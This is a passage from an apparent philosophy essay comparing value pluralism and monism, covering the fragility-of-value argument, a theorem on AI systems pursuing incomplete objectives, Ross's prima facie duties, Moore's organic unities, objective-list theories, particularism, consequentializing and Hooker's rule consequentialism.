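The second claim, that value is fragile, is more alarming. The wiki compares human values to a ten-digit telephone number. If you get one digit wrong, you don't reach someone 90 per cent like your friend.

The main example in *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) is boredom. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind values the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it hasn't. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks each of these futures would be worth almost nothing. He claims that losing any one of at least two values would make the future this bad, but he doesn't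 claim this about every value. In *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important values.

Some arithmetic shows what the claim requires. Suppose there are ten equally important values, and we score a world from 0 to 1 on each. The world's overall score is the average of the ten scores if the values add, and their product if the values multiply. The last column gives the geometric mean, a milder kind of multiplication that takes the tenth root of the product.

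| World | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten values at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Completely losing one of ten equally weighted values reduces the overall score by a tenth if the values are added, and to zero if they are multiplied. Partial losses can have little effect even with multiplication. If the score is the geometric mean, halving one value lowers it by only about 7 per cent, and it collapses only when that value comes very close to zero.

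Neither adding nor multiplying seems right for every value. Consciousness seems to be a value we should multiply by, since it is hard to see what would be good about a world in which nobody experienced anything, and Frankena thought that all the goods on his list depended on experience. Adventure seems more like a value we should add. A world without it might be duller, but its people could still love one another and understand a great deal. We could multiply a score for consciousness by the average score of the other nine values. Losing consciousness would then reduce the total to zero, and losing adventure would reduce it by a ninth.

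Multiplication also fails when things are bad rather than just absent. If we give a world −2 for happiness and −3 for justice, the product is +6, so misery and injustice together would make the world good. Anyone who thinks values multiply has to treat bad things separately.

Boredom is the hardest of Yudkowsky's cases to judge. If an afternoon with an old friend is good, it is not obvious why an identical earlier afternoon should make it worthless, particularly if nobody remembers the earlier one. Many people would say that the thousandth repetition adds much less than the first, which would make the repetitive future far worse than it could have been, but not worthless. A hedonist would say that the repetition takes nothing away from it. Yudkowsky's readers may also be imagining how dull the repetition would be to watch, although the mind he describes never feels bored.

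### An incomplete aim pushed to its limit

Even if values add together, a theory that gets nine out of ten right is nearly as good as a complete one only if pursuing those nine doesn't reduce the tenth. People who pursue the nine as far as they can may use up whatever the tenth depends on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this problem mathematically. In their example, the designers of a website care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 for each. If the designers tell their system to increase only revenue and engagement quality, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, so the total falls to about 14.

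That loss is limited, but their main theorem states when there is no limit. It assumes that people always prefer more of each thing they value, and that a machine pushes its objective as far as it will go. The conditions are roughly:

1. The objective leaves out at least one thing that people value, and nobody ever revises it.
2. The world limits how much of everything people can have, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another.
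3. Whatever overall standard we choose, the possible worlds that meet it lie within a limited range. If we push any valued thing far enough in either direction, the result is either impossible or below the standard. Mathematicians call such a set of worlds compact.
4. At least one omitted thing can get bad enough before it reaches its minimum.

The overall value then eventually falls below the chosen standard, however low, if the omitted thing can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the third condition this is not guaranteed for every incomplete objective.

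This can happen when values add. Suppose a woman keeps moving afternoons from her friends to her work. The first adds 10 units of value to her work, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so she can never gain more than 20. Her friendships lose 5 units, then 10, then 20. She is 5 units better off after one afternoon, no better or worse off after two, and 17.5 units worse off after three. If she counts only her work, every move looks like an improvement. Whether her losses have a limit depends on the fourth condition. Perhaps little worse can happen to a friendship than its ending, but pain can get far worse than mild discomfort, so a theory that leaves out pain is more dangerous than one that leaves out friendship.

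The theorem assumes that people value several things, so none of this is evidence for pluralism. A hedonist will say that an objective that includes only pleasure leaves nothing out. The theorem shows what people would lose if a single-principle account were wrong and someone applied it without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how an incomplete objective can be harmless. If the machine leaves the omitted things unchanged, and its objective ranks outcomes for the rest as people would in those circumstances, any increase in the objective is a real improvement. People can also keep revising the objective to focus on whatever matters most at the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly cites their work among proposals to limit how hard a system pursues its objective. An incomplete moral theory can be harmless in the same way. A hospital that reduces its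 patients' pain and changes nothing else about their lives does good by almost anyone's standard, even if its managers think pain is all that matters.

### How good a very good future is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the idea of fragility to the long-term future. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A "mostly-great" future has at least half that value, and a "eutopia" has at least 90 per cent. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great, and that many futures that sound wonderful would fall far short.

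One of their reasons is that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. They compare this with a person's life. Someone who has severe depression but whose life is otherwise going well may be closer in well-being to an average person than to the most fortunate. In their toy model, each factor gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. Their published figures match a version with five factors. The average future then scores about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one that beats 999 out of 1,000 scores about 0.48. So a future in the top quarter can have only 7 per cent of the value of one of the best.

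If we average the five factors instead of multiplying them, a future that beats three-quarters of the others scores about 0.59 and one that beats 999 out of 1,000 scores about 0.87. The first then has about two-thirds of the value of the second, which is easily enough to count as mostly great by comparison. The pessimistic result also depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get freedom right may be more likely to get the treatment of animals right too. If so, futures that score well on every factor will be more common than the model implies.

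Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that better technology could make theories of welfare disagree more in practice. At present, hedonists, preference theorists and people who believe in a list of goods give fairly similar advice about how to help someone, because money, health and education tend to bring pleasure, satisfy preferences and make it easier to have friends and learn things. Much better technology could make it possible to produce one of these goods without the others. For example, people might create beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge. Someone who believes in a list of goods might think that almost everything of value had gone, while a hedonist might think this the best possible use of resources. If the hedonist is right, spending those resources on a civilisation of friends and scholars instead would be a great waste.

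Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures would come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if few would. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, a view is fussy, because nearly all the resources within reach would have to go to nearly the best use. They argue that most views that put an upper limit on value are fussy too, even though these might seem easier to satisfy. For example, if good and bad things count separately, a huge civilisation might soon get close to the limit for good things, and even a tiny proportion of bad ones could then greatly reduce its value. They think the easygoing views that remain are rather implausible.

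The argument relies on measuring value by gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and a future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if an even chance of eutopia or extinction would be better than that future for certain. On their view, we should therefore prefer a 60 per cent chance of eutopia, with a 40 per cent chance of extinction, to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Many people would refuse the gamble, and by this measure their refusal implies that the certain future has more than half of eutopia's value. But these people might only be unwilling to risk everyone's lives, and the measure can't separate that unwillingness from a judgement about how good the future is. Critics made a similar complaint about Harsanyi's use of gambles to measure how much good an apple did Ann.

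A comment in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value would be barren or hollow. Our own world, even without all its pain, might have no more than that. Saying that a future has almost no value compared with the best is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, which is that it has "almost nothing of worth".

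### When a few values might be enough

Wei Dai points out in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (Dai, 2010) that simple values don't have to create a monotonous world, although the boredom example suggests they would. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it has produced orchids, whales and people who compose music. A hedonist's world could also be full of variety if people enjoyed variety most, but only as long as nothing else produced more pleasure. Such a world therefore wouldn't have to be dull, but hedonism would still give variety no value of its own.

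Complex values can also have simple results. Dai imagines an alien with all the usual human values and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter that feels intense pleasure. As long as the alien lacks the power to do this, it seems much like anyone else. If it gets the power, it makes the universe very simple, although its values are more complex than ours.

Dai thinks people may be a little like this. Most of our values are easy to satisfy. A woman might want five close friends, and perhaps fifty, but she would have no use for a billion. If only a few values can always be satisfied further with more resources, those few will largely determine what a very rich civilisation does, and a theory containing just them might secure nearly everything we want. He notes that this works only if values add. If friendship multiplies the value of everything else, a theory that leaves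 it out fails however many resources people have. Even if values do add, the theory would have to leave enough room for the easily satisfied ones, or its followers might take away the woman's five friends to make space for something else.

The wiki mentions the possibility that only some human values are morally relevant, and that these are simple enough for a philosopher to state. Both sides could then be partly right, since surveys could find nineteen values, or a thousand, while ethics concerned only one of them. One candidate comes from Gray's account of harm. A moral theory could leave out values such as a taste for sugar or a wish to be taller than one's brother.

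But the proposal needs a test for which values are morally relevant, and the test can't exclude a value just because including it would complicate the theory. If the test is whether other people have a claim on us to respect the value, honesty and keeping promises seem to pass along with relieving suffering, so the morally relevant values already include more than one. The proposal also helps only with a theory of morality. A woman who wonders whether her years of friendship with a dying man were good in themselves is asking about the good, and telling her that friendship isn't a moral matter wouldn't answer her question.

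## Keeping several values: lists, duties and formal unity

Someone who thinks that every single-principle account loses something important can keep several values instead. But a pluralist can lose a value too, by reducing it to another, rejecting it or leaving it off her list. She also has to explain what people should do when the values on her list conflict.

### Ross's duties at the bedside

W. D. Ross tried to stay close to what thoughtful people already believe about right and wrong. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, and makes the act right unless something else about it counts more heavily against it. He called this a prima facie duty, but apologised for the name, partly because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be wrong. Even when we are right to break a promise, it still gave us a reason to keep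 it, so we should feel some compunction and try to make it up to the other person.

Ross originally divided these duties into six groups, with fidelity and reparation together in the first. The table shows how they apply to the woman who gave up her holiday to sit with a dying friend and told him that his brother wasn't coming.

| Duty | What it rests on | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, including an implicit one | She promised to come, and by talking to him she implicitly undertakes not to lie |
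| Reparation | A wrong one has done | Nothing, unless she has let him down before |
| Gratitude | Services one has received | Whatever he has done for her over the years |
| Justice | Happiness that doesn't match what people deserve | Nothing obvious |
| Beneficence | The chance to improve others' virtue, intelligence or pleasure | Her company comforts him, and the news gives him knowledge |
| Self-improvement | The chance to improve one's own virtue or intelligence | Perhaps a little |
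| Non-maleficence | The possibility of injuring others | The news hurts him |

Ross compared the way these duties combine to the way several bodies pull on a planet, whose path depends on all of them. He said that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Physicists have a rule for adding gravitational pulls together, but Ross could give no general rules for judging this balance, except that keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services carry a great deal of weight. For the rest, he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

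So the woman can be certain that her promise was a reason to go, but she can have only a more or less probable opinion that going was right. Ross compared this to judging the beauty of a whole poem, which nobody can deduce from a list of its good and bad lines.

Her answer about the brother is harder to judge than her visit. A lie would have broken the implicit undertaking and deprived her friend of knowledge, which Ross thought good in itself, but the truth hurt him. Ross would probably say she was right to tell him, since he asked directly and the hurt was limited. He might have judged differently if her friend had been frightened and the news had ruined his last days. A hedonist has to judge her answer entirely by its effect on people's feelings.

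Ross can also explain why she should drive through a flood to her dying friend rather than take two strangers to theirs. He objected that if our only duty were to produce good, our neighbours would matter morally only as possible beneficiaries. They may also be our creditors, children or friends, and he thought each of these relations gave us a prima facie duty.

Yet friendship isn't on Ross's list of basic duties, so he apparently has to derive its claims from the others. Suppose a colleague once did the woman favours as great as any her friend did, and she made him the same promise. If both men are dying in the same week and would get equal comfort from a visit, gratitude, fidelity and beneficence give her no more reason to visit one than the other. Most people would think she should go to her friend. If they're right, Ross has reduced part of the value of friendship to promises and favours.

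### A heap of duties

Critics have called Ross's theory an unconnected heap of duties. They complain that nothing explains why some duties are on the list and others aren't, and that he gives no guidance when they conflict. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, replies that Ross does systematise ordinary morality by deriving many familiar duties from a few basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, rests on gratitude for what one's country has provided, on an implicit promise people make by living there, and on the good that laws do. If a government is bad enough, its laws no longer do good and the duty becomes weaker.

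The list is also open to argument. Someone can shorten it by showing that one duty is a case of another, as Ross did when he argued that justice and self-improvement both fall under a general duty to produce good, which leaves five basic duties. Someone can also lengthen it by finding a consideration that the other duties don't explain, and the case of the friend and the colleague might provide one. McNaughton points out that Euclid's geometry has five axioms and nobody denies on that account that it is a system.

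The comparison with Euclid answers the charge that the theory has no structure, but it does less to show that the basic duties belong together. Euclid's axioms together imply theorems that none of them implies alone, and they never conflict. If critics ask why there are exactly these five duties, Ross can only say that he has found no way to reduce them further and sees no reason to expect one.

Ross had two replies about conflicts between duties. The first was that philosophers who think we should always produce the most good, and who count both knowledge and pleasure as good, must also rely on an opinion about which is better when they have to choose between them. This is fair, but it doesn't affect hedonists, who have only one good to measure. His second reply was that our acts have endlessly varied effects on people's pleasure, so hedonism isn't the easily applied test that its supporters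 sometimes claim. Hedonists can accept that and still say that the amount of pleasure settles what is right, even if nobody can measure it.

McNaughton shows that Ross can settle some conflicts without ranking duties. Suppose a surgeon could kill one patient to save another. The gain to one roughly cancels the loss to the other, so beneficence doesn't favour either choice, and the duty not to injure people decides the matter. If killing the one would save five, beneficence favours it, and we have to judge how much the duty not to kill weighs. McNaughton suggests that a pluralist could hold that no amount of good ever outweighs an injury as serious as killing an innocent child. This would add a nearly absolute prohibition to a theory whose duties can normally be outweighed. He finds such a rule unattractive for promises, since most people think that even a solemn promise should sometimes give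 way.

So pluralists can say more about conflicts than their critics allow. But two careful people may agree about every duty the woman had and still disagree about whether she should have told her friend the truth, and neither can use Ross's theory to prove the other wrong.

### Moore's wholes

G. E. Moore kept several goods but, unlike Ross, thought the right act is always the one that produces the most good. In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he wrote that the most valuable things we know are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Friendship and beauty therefore carry great weight in his account, but a promise matters only if keeping it produces something good or is good in itself.

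His account also includes the organic unities he used against Sidgwick, which are wholes whose value isn't the sum of their parts' values. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the book's first chapter, he gives the example of being conscious of something beautiful. With made-up numbers, a painting in a locked room might be worth 1, and someone's awareness of a blank wall might also be worth 1. If the values simply added up, awareness of the painting would be worth about 2. Moore thought it was worth far more, say 50, although neither part was worth much separately.

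He insisted that the painting is still worth only 1 when someone looks at it. The extra 48 belongs to the whole. The painting is also more than a means to that value, because the visitor's appreciation of it couldn't exist without it. The bus that takes her to the gallery is only a means, since the same good would exist if she could have got there without it.

This idea helps explain how sadness could have made the woman's week better, which is awkward for hedonists. Suppose her visit was worth 10 apart from her feelings, and her sadness at her friend's death was worth −3. Simple addition gives 7, so the week would have been better if she had felt nothing. Many people would think it worse to sit by a dying friend and feel nothing. Moore was unsure whether adding something bad could ever make a good whole better, but he thought it possible and said that ethics had to allow for it. If he is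 right, the visit with her sadness could be worth more than 10.

The drawback is that nobody can calculate the value of a whole in advance. A philosopher who dislikes the total can always say that the parts form an organic unity, which makes the theory too easy to adjust. The principle may also be unnecessary. We could instead say that sadness is bad in most circumstances but good when it is a response to a real loss, and then add up the values as before. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* contrasts organic unities with mere sums of value and casts doubt on Moore's principle. Either way, a theory based only on the amount of sadness will give the wrong value for the woman's week.

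### Lists of what is good for people

Moore was writing about what is simply good, whereas philosophers who defend objective lists are usually writing about welfare. They hold that several things are good for people whether or not people want them. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven such goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (thinking well about how to live) and religion. In 2013 Guy Fletcher proposed achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Eden Lin defended pluralism about well-being in 2014.

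Both lists include friendship, so both can explain why Kagan's deceived businessman was unlucky even though he died happy. But Finnis's list omits pleasure, and Fletcher's omits knowledge. If the dying man benefited from learning about his brother, Finnis can say the benefit was knowledge. Fletcher has to attribute it to something else, perhaps an honest friendship, or deny that the man benefited. A list of several goods can therefore omit something that other thoughtful people consider obviously good.

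Lists of goods can also leave out what is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kagan's point that a theory of well-being also needs an account of ill-being. Treating bad things as missing goods isn't enough. A man with no friends and a man whose friends are secretly robbing him may both lack friendship, but the second seems worse off in a way that the lack of friendship doesn't explain. Even a hedonist needs to list pain separately, since being in pain is different from having no pleasure.

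These disagreements strengthen the monist's complaint that a bare list doesn't explain why its items are on it. Pluralists can reply that a hedonist has no deeper reason for including pleasure, but that doesn't help us choose between Finnis's list and Fletcher's. Fletcher has a better answer, which is that all his goods involve the person's own attitudes in some way, since nobody can have a friend she doesn't care about or achieve something without trying. This makes it easier to believe that they are good *for her*, and gives him a reason to doubt whether knowing a fact she has no interest in belongs on the list.

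If the shared feature of involving a person's attitudes fully explained why Fletcher's goods are good, it would be the one basic value, and he would be a monist. He can avoid this by treating the feature as something every good must have rather than as what makes it good. Caring about stamps involves a person's attitudes as much as caring about a friend does, but it may be worth less.

### Reasons that change sides

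Jonathan Dancy thinks that even Ross relied too much on general principles. In *Ethics without Principles* (2004), he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Evidence is known to work this way. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way, and his view is known as particularism.

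Lying doesn't always seem to count against an act. A father playing Cheat with his children has to lie because the game requires it, and this doesn't seem to make what he does any worse. But as McNaughton explains, Ross can agree. Ross thought that lying is normally wrong because it breaks an implicit promise and injures someone, and the father does neither. We can therefore explain why lying sometimes doesn't matter by appealing to more basic duties that always matter.

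Pleasure is a harder case for Ross because it doesn't always count in favour of an act. A torturer's enjoyment, for example, seems to make things worse. Ross held that pleasure is good unless it comes from a bad disposition or the person deserves to be without it. Dancy would expect endless further exceptions. Ross could say that two exceptions are hardly a reason to give up principles altogether, and so far the evidence seems to favour him.

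A particularist has no list of values from which friendship could be left out. He can say that the woman's loyalty mattered in her situation without claiming that loyalty always matters. But he then has little to tell someone who wants to know what to do at another deathbed, except that experience improves a person's judgement, as it does a doctor's. Ross isn't in a strong position to object, since he also leaves the final decision to perception, but he can say in advance that a promise will count for something.

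### One principle with any number of terms

A theory can have a single principle and still contain as many values as Ross's. "Always maximise value" is one principle, but it does not specify how many things have value. A formula for the value of an outcome could contain only pleasure, or it could add terms for knowledge, friendship, beauty and kept promises, each with its own weight. Economists and computer scientists call such a formula a utility function, and the instruction to maximise it is the same however many terms it has.

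A theory has formal unity if it has a single principle that doesn't reduce the number of basic values. Even Ross's theory has formal unity in this sense. He says that the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness, and this formula covers every right act without making him a monist.

Some philosophers have used this flexibility to restate rival theories as forms of consequentialism, a move they call consequentializing. In the earlier example of the promise to Edward, a scaled-down version of a case in *The Right and the Good*, keeping the promise would produce 100 units of good, and breaking it would produce 101 for James. Ross says you should keep it. A consequentializer can get the same verdict by counting a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself, worth −20. Breaking the promise then scores 81, and keeping it scores 100.

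In a harder case, you could stop two strangers from breaking their promises by breaking your own. If each broken promise scores −20, breaking yours gives a total of −20 and keeping it gives −40, so you should break it. Many people think you should keep it anyway. The consequentializer can match their verdict with another adjustment, giving each person a separate scale. On yours, breaking your own promise might score −50 and each stranger's −20, so keeping yours gives −40 and is better by 10. On a stranger's scale, his own promise would count for more.

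The principle is still "produce the best outcome", but "best" now means best relative to the person acting, and each of Ross's duties now counts in how she ranks outcomes. Nozick called a similar move gimmicky. The philosopher Paul Hurley complained that the ranking of outcomes can become an "explanatory fifth wheel".

We wrote −50 on the scale because we already thought you should keep your promise, so we can't use the number to explain why you should.

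*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* defends consequentializing against the charge that it is empty. Philosophers who rank outcomes to match another theory's verdicts do have to look at that theory first, but that is only how they found the ranking, and they might have reached it independently. Douglas Portmore, for example, suggests adjusting our judgements about which outcomes are better and which acts are right until they agree. The result would be two theories that give the same verdicts but incompatible explanations of them. Philosophers can also restate consequentialism as a theory of duties, so consequentializing doesn't show that consequentialism is more basic than theories of duty.

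This may rescue consequentializing as a theory of right action, but it doesn't provide a simple account of the good. Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, explains why the number of principles in a theory can mislead us about how many values it contains. If someone says that you ought to give her £20, you can ask why, and the answer will be a fact, such as that you borrowed it. He thinks that Ross's prima facie duties pick out facts of this kind, which recommend an act and explain why we ought to do it. We should therefore count a theory's values by counting these facts, and a consequentialized version of Ross's theory has as many of them as the original.

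### Hooker's ideal code

Brad Hooker has made the most serious attempt to keep the duties while relying on a single principle. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is roughly the one that would do the most good if nearly everyone in each new generation internalized it, with some priority for the worst off. This kind of view dates back to at least 1712, when George Berkeley wrote that rules should aim at the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

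Hooker's code contains much of what Ross wanted, including rules against injuring people and breaking promises, and permission to favour friends and family. It also gives better verdicts than a theory that judges each act by its results. Ross imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom had made the other a promise. Breaking it couldn't damage general trust in promises, because nobody else would know. Ross thought that the promise still counted, and that anyone who denied this hadn't reflected on what a promise is. Hooker can agree that it counts, because the best code won't let people break promises whenever nobody would find out. If people learned a rule with that exception, they would trust each other less.

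He argues by reflective equilibrium that his principle fits our considered judgements about as well as Ross's list does, and has the advantage of explaining what the duties have in common. This argument doesn't assume from the start that we should maximise the good. If he is right, a simple theory can be better than a list without overruling many of our judgements, and the question of how far to trust them matters much less.

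But this explanation still makes promises depend on usefulness, though that of the code and not of each promise. If economists discovered that people would be slightly better off under a code that released them from promises to the dying, then on Hooker's view the woman's promise would no longer bind her in the same way. Most people would think that she still owed her friend the visit, because of what she had said to him in the spring. Stratton-Lake adds that good people tend to be moved by the facts that make their acts right. If the code's usefulness ultimately makes her visit right, it is strange that we would think less of her for going for that reason. Hooker can reply that her promise is her reason for going, and that the code explains only why promises give people reasons. This reply separates the two questions reasonably well, though a follower of Ross will say that promises never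 needed the further explanation.

Alan Thomas developed this complaint in 2000. He argued that if we accept Hooker's principle only because it agrees with the duties we already recognise, the principle adds nothing to those duties. Thomas also found it unlikely that all our ethical beliefs would stem from a single principle. According to Thomas, Hooker replied that this is indeed surprising.

Brand-Ballard (2007), in *Why One Basic Principle?*, replies that a single principle has practical advantages even if it requires the same acts as a list. He thinks critics overlook these advantages because they appear mainly when we have to decide whether our basic duties support some further duty. Suppose a hospice wants to know whether its nurses have a duty to tell patients, unasked, that a relative has refused to visit. A follower of Ross has to consider whether silence breaks an implicit promise,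 how much the knowledge is worth and how much the news will hurt, and then judge the balance. A follower of Hooker only has to ask which rule for nurses would do the most good if people generally accepted it.

Ross's supporters might say that they don't need this help, because experienced people can judge such matters well enough. Brand-Ballard points out that particularists make the same argument against them. When Dancy argues that good judgement makes general duties unnecessary, pluralists reply that principles are useful guides in unfamiliar cases. They can't easily dismiss that reply when Hooker uses it to defend one principle over five.

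This is a good reply to the charge of idleness, but it has limits. A single question can still be hard to answer, and the hospice might find it harder to predict the effects of a general rule than to judge what its patients are owed. Convenience also isn't evidence that a principle is true, as Zhao argued against anti-realists who prefer simple theories because they are easier to use. Brand-Ballard suggests a way to connect convenience and truth, using a point from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. It would be odd if scientific principles that worked wherever we could check them became unreliable just where we could no longer observe. Perhaps a moral principle that gives the right answers in clear cases deserves similar trust in hard ones.

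But Ross's list also gives the right answers in the clear cases. Hooker and Ross may still disagree about the hospice's question, and their agreement about promises to friends and about murder wouldn't help the nurses decide which of them to follow.
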